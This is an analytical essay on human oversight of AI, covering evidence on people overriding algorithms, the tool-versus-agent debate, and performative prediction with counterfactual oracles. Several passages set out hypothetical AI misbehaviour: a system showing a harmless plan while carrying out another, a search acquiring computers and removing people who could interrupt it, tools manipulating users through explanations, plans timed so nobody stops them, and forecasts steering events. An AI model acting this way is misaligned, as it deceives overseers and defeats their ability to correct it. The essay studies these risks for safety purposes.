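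As with refused loans, nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The software might release a man whom the judge detained. His record may look harmless, but the judge may have seen something in court that the data do not include. If so, assuming that he would behave like released defendants with similar records makes the software look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. A lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants, for example, and a strict judge 80. Because their caseloads are similar, a researcher can have the software pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The behaviour of all 90 is on record, so no one has to guess what a jailed person would have done. The strict judges drew the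 extra people they jailed from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than choosing the riskiest.

A second problem was that judges might care about things other than the total amount of crime. A judge who seems to predict badly may be trying to prevent violence in particular, or to avoid jailing one racial group more than another. Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that courts could get the same gains while reducing racial disparities. That answers two of the most likely explanations, though a judge could have other aims. The simulations also assume that courts follow the ranking, so they don't show what happens when a judge sees it and can reject it.

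*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares judges with the algorithm at each judge's own release rate, so that no judge counts as a bad predictor merely for wanting to release more people. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges were close to the human in the off-switch game whose decision carries no information about the plan. The other 10 per cent overrode the algorithm without making decisions less accurate, so the result is not evidence against every veto. But if a court gives all its judges the same freedom to override, most of the overrides will be bad.

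### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together did on the same task. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are largely about AI advisers rather than agents.

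Effects are measured in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. A positive figure means the human and AI together did better than the comparison. In every row of the table except the second, the comparison is whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
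| All tasks, against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Tasks where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, which made up about 85 per cent of the results. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant on its own, although the difference between the two kinds of task was. Someone writing a report with AI can leave the routine passages to it. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between their answers.

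The last two rows matter most for a veto. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with earlier experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. When they had to identify birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

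To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63 per cent) in every 100 images. The people reading hotel reviews overturned more right answers than wrong ones, for a net loss of 4 correct answers in every 100.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly found that forecasters' ability to detect when a model would help was closely associated with their accuracy. This complicates the usual case for human review, because organisations tend to bring in AI for tasks at which it outperforms their staff, and those are the tasks at which staff are least able to supervise it.

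The results behind the average also varied widely between experiments, most of which were run in artificial settings. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed the results. The AI systems tested are also now outdated. Newer models will have overtaken people on some tasks where people used to do better alone, which would make losses more common unless the reviewers or the procedures have also improved.

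### Cardiologists and a better-informed machine

An experiment on diagnosing a heart condition shows how much a reviewer's freedom to reject good advice can worsen decisions. Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors diagnose it from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they often miss the low-gradient form, in which the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than usual. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that analyses the scan's measurements but not its images would help doctors diagnose the condition.

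The study used 200 echocardiograms from a hospital in Arkansas. A panel of outside experts had agreed that 100 showed severe stenosis. The other 100 were controls, half with moderate stenosis and half with mild stenosis or none. Five cardiologists from the hospital first read 100 scans unaided, without knowing what the study was about. They then received training and read the other 100 with the software's results. After a break of at least four weeks, they read all 200 again, this time with the software's results for only the first 100.

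The software flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones, in patients who had signs of heart damage. It flagged none of the rest. The cardiologists found 79.4 per cent of the severe cases without it and 83.8 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073). The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random severe case above a random control. It rose from 0.865 to 0.883, also not a significant change (*p* = 0.064). None of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the software's advice, and those who accepted more of it generally improved more.

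The assistance did have other benefits. Average reading time fell from about 6.0 to 4.5 minutes, and decisions about whom to refer for further tests improved significantly. The abstract also lists better agreement between the cardiologists, but according to the results section, this improvement was not significant.

The effect of the cardiologists' veto can be estimated by assuming that they gave yes-or-no answers, which fits the published figures. The area under the curve is then the average of the share of severe cases they identified and the share of controls they cleared. On this estimate, the cardiologists raised about 7 false alarms per 100 controls with assistance. Adopting all the software's flags would have produced 18 false alarms and missed no cases. The cardiologists therefore avoided about 11 false alarms per 100 controls, but missed about 16 of every 100 severe cases that the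 software had found. A false alarm usually leads to another test, while a missed case may leave a fatal disease untreated, so the veto seems to have done more harm than good in this sample.

This result probably wouldn't hold in an ordinary clinic. Half of the scans showed severe disease, far more than a hospital would normally see, and false alarms matter more when most patients are healthy. The experts also replaced eight scans whose image quality was too poor for a firm conclusion. The study defined severe stenosis by much the same clinical guideline thresholds that the software applies, which may partly explain the software's perfect score. In an earlier test on American patients, the same software found only 82.2 per cent of severe cases, so a cardiologist who followed it without question would have missed the rest.

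Echo IQ, which sells the software, sponsored the study. One of the five authors works for the company, and two others, including the lead author, received consulting fees and travel assistance from it. The statistician declared no conflicts. The company would have preferred a clear improvement, so these ties don't explain the disappointing main result. They are more of a reason for caution about a later analysis that left out the one cardiologist whose accuracy got worse. The improvement among the remaining four was significant (*p* = 0.005), but removing the worst result after seeing the data is likely to make the improvement look better than it should.

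Playford and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of trust and to old reporting habits. In other settings, reviewers tend to err the other way and accept wrong advice. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether a reviewer's trust varies with the quality of the advice. Training the cardiologists to accept every recommendation would have helped in this study but done harm wherever the software missed a case.

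### Failures that averages miss

People who favour a veto make the strong counterargument that average accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree. They note that rare errors in radiology and bail decisions may be extremely harmful, so it may be worth involving people who prevent those errors even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

In the off-switch example, where the plan is good 99 per cent of the time and a bad plan causes a loss of 20, the reviewer's veto improves the result only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the loss from a bad plan rises to 500 and the system's accuracy stays the same, she can err up to about 34 per cent of the time and still improve the result.

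But this only works if the reviewer catches the disasters. A reviewer who is good at spotting ordinary mistakes may never have seen a catastrophic one, and a normal experiment is unlikely to show how she would react. If a disaster occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The existing studies therefore can't show how well people stop rare disasters. To find out, someone would have to show reviewers realistic examples and count how many they catch.

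Correlated failures are a separate concern. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same diagnostic software and each has one case a day. If errors are independent and occur 1 per cent of the time, about ten patients a day get a wrong diagnosis. If all the errors come from a shared fault that appears on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 patients get a wrong diagnosis on that day and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but the hospitals could probably correct ten errors in a day and might not have the staff to correct 1,000. Human reviewers have varied training and experience, so a few of them might notice the fault and warn the rest. This is a better argument for giving people the power to suspend the software everywhere than for having a doctor approve each diagnosis. The argument is weaker if the doctors all learned to read scans from the same software.

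A system's average accuracy is even less informative when someone is attacking it, because an attacker does not choose cases at random. Loan software may be right about 99 per cent of ordinary applications, but a fraudster who discovers what it wrongly approves will send it a hundred more of the same. A loan officer could stop him by phoning the shop he claims to own. Just rereading the form would help much less, because he wrote it to look convincing.

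The off-switch game assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human and always carries out the plan it showed her. A system that has its own goals or is under an attacker's control could describe a harmless plan and carry out a different one. The veto would then fail even if she judged the plan perfectly, unless she could independently check what the system was about to do and stop it without its cooperation.

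## The proposal to build AI that only advises, and the objections to it

If a reviewer can't be sure that a system will carry out the plan it showed her, one remedy is to build systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was criticising a research group that hoped to build "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals would be reliably good for people. Both sides were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed an AGI would be an agent without explaining why it couldn't be a tool.

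### A tool reports and an agent executes

The passage on tools, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both use their existing data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well.

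Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks for a route to the airport, and the software shows two, one taking 35 minutes and the other 40. She knows the faster one passes a school at closing time, so she takes the other. The software scores the routes, but in Karnofsky's view it is not trying to maximise anything by getting her to follow its suggestion, so it has no reason to trick her.

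He distinguished a tool from an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions. Writers at the institute mostly imagined an oracle as a confined agent with its own goals. A tool would have no goals and would not need to be confined. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not deceive anyone on purpose.

Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to work like this by default, because nearly all existing software could work this way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system must score possible actions before it executes one. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the second.

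Karnofsky answered the usual objections to building a tool rather than an agent. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to gather data. He proposed giving it a fixed data set and letting it recommend further data collection, which people could then approve. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore research on Friendly AI too, and that the right protection against such a person was security.

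A year earlier, he had written the idea out as a short program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. In the version that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed, the program works as follows:

1. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, *U*.
2. It takes an action *a* from a list of possible actions and predicts the outcome, *f*(*a*, *D*), from a fixed data set *D*.
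3. It scores the outcome, and keeps the action if the score is the highest so far.
4. When it has gone through the whole list, it passes the winning action to a function called report().

The program finds the action with the highest value of *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) and displays it. Its report breaks the action into parts and shows what should happen at different times and under different assumptions. A programmer could turn this tool into an agent just by replacing report() with a function that executes the action.

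Tallinn objected that anyone could easily turn an advisory AI into one that acts by adding a main loop, a few lines of code that repeatedly query the tool for the best next action and execute it. In his example, the loop queried the tool for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

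Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be trivial, but he doubted that a sensible user would want to. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was neither easy nor tempting. Self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers, so that part of the example no longer holds. He also accepted that his tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. The proposal was meant to stop a machine from acting on its own initiative, and it gave no protection against a person who asked for a plan to seize power.

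### What the program leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought the program looked simple only because its function names hid the difficult work. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, listed four components that Karnofsky had named without saying how they would work:

- a way to work out what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts the consequences of an action
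- a way to find a good plan without checking every possible plan
- a way to explain the plan to the user.

The planning component matters because no computer can check every possible action. Even route-finding software does not check every route, and uses shortcuts that may miss the best one. Yudkowsky compared this to solving a Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution but finding the shortest solution is very hard. It took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own programs. Its plan would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

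Explaining a recommendation is even harder. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool outputs a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a protein that cures cancer, the user can't check this by reading the sequence. Protein-structure software has since made part of that check easier, but anyone who relies on it is trusting a second program. Yudkowsky expected users to end up taking one answer after another on faith.

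The obvious repair is to make the tool prefer plans that people can understand. But then the program has to choose its words by their effect on the user, and somebody has to specify which effect counts as success. Yudkowsky considered three possibilities:

- *Accurate beliefs.* The program could choose a plan that works only because of how the user reacts to a true prediction. One reader's example was a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, learns that he will certainly die soon, and kills himself.
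- *A good outcome.* The program could tell the user something false if believing it would lead her to do what the program scores as best.
- *A happy user.* The program could persuade her to take drugs.

Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no reason to manipulate anyone. But in each of these cases, the programmers' definition of a good explanation rewards manipulation, even though the program takes no action itself.

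In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky proposed avoiding this with a fixed method of printing the plan and answering questions about it, which would not aim at any effect on the reader. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a burning house. One plan saves someone's grandmother but destroys her music collection, and another saves both. If the user asks about the effects of the first plan, should the answer mention the music collection? Every action has too many effects to list, so a useful answer must pick out the ones the user cares about. That requires much of the knowledge of human values that the tool was supposed to do without.

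Karnofsky replied that ordinary software companies deal with this problem all the time. Nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but the route map shows drivers what they need to know, and engineers improve it when it doesn't. This is a good answer where mistakes are minor and easy to notice, as when a driver ends up in a traffic jam and loses 20 minutes. It is weaker for a plan to restructure a country's pension system, because an error may appear only after thirty years of contributions.

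Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. "The Off-Switch Game", published four years later, gives part of the answer. In its model, a veto is valuable only if the person's decision depends on how good the plan is. A reviewer who can't inspect the plan has to judge it from the report. If the report makes bad plans look like good ones, her approval is no evidence that the plan is good, however careful she is.

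Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued similarly in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the criterion for a good summary plays the same role as an agent's goal, and is just as dangerous if someone gets it wrong. People couldn't choose the criterion by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. They could train the system on small problems whose answers they knew, but this would not guarantee honest summaries of plans that affect the future of humanity.

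Armstrong found one advantage in a tool over an agent. An agent could carry out a plan to kill a long list of people one after another. People following a tool's instructions to do the same would notice after the first death or two and stop. But a tool that ranks plans by their chance of success would take this into account, and would favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

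### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed these designs in a scheme of four types in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The bank could use the four types as follows.

| Type | What it does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Estimates the chance that an applicant will repay |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Processes today's applications, then stops |
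| Sovereign | Pursues an open-ended mandate | Runs the lending business for years |
| Tool | Runs as ordinary software, with no goals of its own | Calculates and displays the options |

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, points out that a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle that far outperforms people. An oracle also differs little from a genie, because a system that can specify exactly how to process the day's applications has already done most of the processing.

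Bostrom doubted that a very capable tool would stay a tool. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length his description of software that receives a formal definition of success and searches for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may first plan how to search, including which data to gather and how to use its computers. One effective plan might be to acquire more computers and get rid of anyone who could interrupt the search. The software would carry out this plan before it had any answer to report, so requiring people to execute the answer would not prevent the harm. Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could at least see the criteria that determined its behaviour.

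This is a problem only if the search can affect something outside itself. A planning program on a computer with no network connection and a fixed time limit can't acquire other machines, even if doing so would score well. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to restrict what a tool can do while it works out an answer, as well as what happens to the answer afterwards.

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) describes another route, through the people who follow the advice. A good plan makes the best use of the resources its user controls, including the AI itself, which may be faster and cleverer than anything else she has. So for many goals, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by having people consult the AI at every step and do what it recommends.

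One commenter objected that a limited request should get a limited answer, since someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. But he accepted that he had a toy example and did not know how far it extended to real systems.

The objection applies at least to ordinary business advice. If a bank asks how to process loan applications at half the cost, a sensible consultant might recommend software that approves the simple ones automatically. A tool could give the same advice without any deception or desire for power. If the board accepted that advice for good commercial reasons, the bank would have an agent because a tool recommended one.

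Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) is the most developed defence of limiting AI to bounded tasks. Drexler, an engineer, questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with goals about the whole world. He described a large collection of services, each of which does a particular task with limited time and resources. A translation service could translate better than any human without having any use for money or political influence. Other services could help people design new services, so AI research could speed up without any single program rewriting itself. Some services could act as agents, but only within a bounded task.

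This avoids much of Karnofsky's difficulty because it doesn't require every system to stop at a report. It also gives engineers something they can check. They can give the loan service access to today's applications and a spending limit, then shut it down in the evening. The weak point is that services can be combined. Services that plan, write emails and make payments may each be harmless, but someone who links them in a loop has built an agent. Current language models also translate, program and answer medical questions with the same network, so the boundaries Drexler had in mind no longer follow from what each program can do. They now have to come mainly from the permissions and time limits a company sets.

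### Speed and learning

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes two arguments that tools will lose to agents even if tools are possible and safer. One is economic. People usually want a result rather than advice, so they will pay more for a car that takes them to the airport than for directions. An agent also saves the time a person would spend reading, thinking and approving.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost of that delay. If people account for a share *h* of the time in each cycle of work, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

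overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. Suppose a cycle takes an hour, half for the software's analysis and half for human approval. Software that is ten times faster cuts the cycle to 33 minutes, which makes the process about 1.8 times faster. If the analysis took no time, the cycle would still take 30 minutes, so the process could at most double in speed. If approval took only 10 per cent of the original hour, the limit would be ten times the original speed.

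The incentive to remove the reviewer grows as the software gets faster. With the same figures, dropping the approval step would double the pace at the start. Once the software is ten times faster, dropping it would cut the cycle from 33 minutes to 3, an elevenfold gain, even though the reviewer works just as she did before.

The law applies to steps that must follow one another. A bank with independent applications could hire ten officers to review them at the same time, and none would hold up the others. The bank would spend more on wages but avoid the delay. In many decisions, an extra half-hour also does little harm. Choosing where to build a hospital, for example, can wait overnight without anyone losing a market.

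Trading on financial markets is the opposite case, because a firm that reacts a fraction of a second late may lose the trade. Gwern mentions Knight Capital as an example of what happens when firms cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. In 2012, the American firm's trading software malfunctioned and placed faulty orders that cost it more than 400 million dollars in under an hour. The speed that makes agents profitable can therefore also make their errors ruinous, and a firm that ignores these rare failures will overestimate what it gains by removing people.

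Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they choose their own data and computations. Suppose a bank wants to find the credit score, out of 1,000 possible scores, above which everyone repays and below which everyone defaults. If it learns from randomly chosen applicants, it needs on the order of 1,000 loan outcomes to find the cutoff exactly. If it picks whom to test, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes about ten. In general, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε can fall from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

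Real repayment is less simple, but similar gains occur throughout machine learning. A system can concentrate on the important parts of an image, spend longer on hard problems or request examples of the cases it gets wrong. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions absent from those records.

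Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to give an answer, as a tool does, so it can match the best tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act and that its mistakes while learning do no serious harm, but most people who favour tools worry about those mistakes.

The learning argument also uses "action" for several different things. A program that decides which part of an image to examine does not change anything in the world. AlphaGo could learn by playing millions of games against itself and then only recommend moves to a human player. So a developer can often get the benefits of active learning in training and still sell an adviser. The argument is stronger where the necessary data come only from real decisions. The bank has to lend money and see who repays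 to find its dividing line. Karnofsky's proposal for data collection would require a loan officer to approve each such test, which she could easily do for ten tests but not for ten million.

Gwern also questions Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, Google Maps. Google tests changes on users, collects data about where they go and has a commercial interest in keeping them. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the software then measures. The system as a whole maximises something, even though it may look like a tool to a driver.

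### How the predictions turned out

For a while, Karnofsky's default looked right. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could answer questions on almost any subject but left people to act on the answers. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion from April 2023, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was proving right in the end because developers were already turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

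Measurements since then support that judgement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

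A correction in March 2026 lowered these figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figures also describe tasks on which the model fails half the time, and most of them involve software, where a program can often check the result. The horizon does not measure how long companies let agents work without supervision. But a system that can finish half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two working days is very different from one that displays a route and waits for the user.

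Developers turned tools into agents in much the way Tallinn had predicted. A language model produces text, and that text can be a command. A short program runs the command, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next command. The same model can therefore serve as a tool or an agent, depending on the program around it.

Karnofsky also wrongly expected programmers to build such systems by understanding how to turn data into predictions and then writing that understanding into code. Instead, they trained large networks whose workings they only partly understand. Such a network has no separate line of code that scores each action, so nobody can make it safe just by deleting the step that would then execute the action.

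Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. Working out what a user wants has proved easier than his reply suggested. Another participant in the 2023 discussion noted that a language model asked to fill a cauldron would probably have the common sense not to flood the room, unlike the AI in a well-known illustration of how hard it is to give an AI a simple goal. That observation was about models roughly as capable as GPT-4, and common sense about such a task doesn't guarantee good judgement about plans nobody has tried.

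His worry about the report has held up better. OpenAI trained its chat models partly on people's ratings, so the models learned to produce answers that raters liked. Gwern points out that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong, especially on subjects they don't know well. The training rewarded convincing explanations whether or not they were correct, even though these systems only answered questions.

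### The case for restraint now

The commercial success of agents does not show that people ought to build them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, accepts much of the economic argument and concludes that governments must step in. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one job.

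Aguirre's measures include legal limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI systems, and stricter liability for systems that combine all three properties. The limits on computing power are important because autonomy is easy to add later. An inspector who approves a chat model cannot rule out that someone will later run it in a loop that lets it act on its own, but very large data centres are hard to hide. But the limits would also hold back large systems that only advise, and they would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Countries that fear falling behind would also have to agree to the limits and check on each other.

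Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change their procedures, satisfy regulators and learn what the technology does badly. On this view, Amdahl's law also makes a rapid takeover by agents less likely, because the steps that AI can't speed up limit the speed of the whole process. A clinical trial that software plans in a minute still takes years to produce results from patients.

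Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are options between a person who approves every action and a machine that nobody controls. Companies can audit systems, monitor them, restrict their permissions and install automatic cut-offs like the circuit breakers in a building. The two expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work, and think businesses will want it because a poorly controlled agent makes too many expensive mistakes to be worth using.

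METR's results don't refute them, since a model can be capable of a task for years before most firms trust it with one. The incentive they describe is real, but it depends on who is harmed by the mistakes. The bank will soon notice if its agent lends to people who don't repay. But if the agent wrongly refuses sound applicants, the bank loses a little business without noticing, while the applicants may lose their shops.

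## Predictors without goals, and predictions that change events

A system can cause a loan applicant to lose her shop without refusing the loan or recommending a refusal. If software predicts that she is likely to default, the bank may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this example and calls such predictions performative, because publishing or acting on them changes the chance of the predicted event.

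A forecast can also look wrong because it influenced events. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, fewer people fall ill than predicted, even though the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without the measures.

A forecast can change events even if the system that produced it has no goals. Karnofsky thought a tool would be safe partly because it would have no reason to manipulate its user, but that doesn't rule out this effect.

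### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a widely read system publishes the probability of a run on a bank next week. If the published figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 0.02. If it is 0.3 or higher, many depositors try to withdraw their money before everyone else does, and the true probability is 0.95.

A forecast of 0.02 or 0.95 would be accurate once published, because the probability of a run depends on the announcement. The bank's finances therefore don't settle which number is right in advance. Whoever picks the number is choosing whether the bank will almost certainly get through the week or almost certainly face a run.

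Suppose the developer rewards the system only for accuracy, measured by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. An accurate forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0196 for 0.02 and 0.0475 for 0.95. The system therefore scores better by publishing 0.02.

Depositors would want the same thing, but only by coincidence. If the chance of a run were 0.1 even when depositors stayed calm, an accurate forecast of 0.1 would have an expected error of 0.09, and the system would score better by publishing 0.95 and starting the panic. The score rewards causing whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of which is better for people.

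In other cases, no forecast is accurate. Suppose the government will guarantee deposits if the system puts the chance of a bank run at 0.3 or higher. The guarantee would cut that chance to 0.01, and without it the chance would be 0.4, so any forecast the system publishes will be wrong. The government would still want the warning, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks generally want self-defeating forecasts.

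### Why a good track record is not enough

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a performative model can be good. Let θ stand for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. If ℓ measures the error on a single case *Z*, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that results from using it. In the first version of the bank example, 0.02 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.02 is optimal.

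Companies often retrain a model when its predictions go wrong, and this can lead to the worse forecast. If the system starts by publishing 0.4, it will see runs 95 per cent of the time. Retraining moves its forecast to 0.95, where it stays because the forecast now matches the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data don't change too sharply with the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. The bank example doesn't meet these conditions, because depositors' behaviour changes abruptly at 0.3. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the highest performative risk.

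A forecast that minimizes expected error can also be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 + *t* makes the true chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2*t*. The accurate forecast is 0.75, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 0.83 is too high, because the true chance is then about 0.77, but its expected squared error is only 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which outweighs the inaccuracy.

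An auditor can't rule out this kind of influence by checking forecasts against outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes. An auditor who compared the 0.95 forecasts with the runs that followed would find the forecasts well calibrated.

### An oracle that learns from unread answers

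Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to stop an oracle from gaining anything through its influence. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process determines whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually people do see it, but the oracle shuts down first and gets no reward, whatever happens next.
3. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

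Let *F* be the quantity the oracle predicts, *o* its answer, and *S* a score that is highest, on average, when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle's reward is *S*(*F*, *o*) if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and zero otherwise, so it does best by reporting E[*F* | erasure], the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because what happens there does not affect its reward.

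Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When someone read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once read, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read.

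The design works only for questions that a machine can score after the answer is erased. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment after the erasure. People also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

Erasures also have drawbacks. If they happen once in 100 questions, the oracle learns from only one answer in 100, and that erased answer might have been an urgent warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that avoids these problems, in which erasures happen only in the system's internal model of the world.

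A more basic limit is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose a weaker bank has a 40 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 40 per cent, a newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 95 per cent, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This leaves little room for a manipulative message, but it doesn't solve the bank's problem, since answering "yes" to "Will there be a run?" could cause one.

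### Scientist AI and the difference between facts and claims

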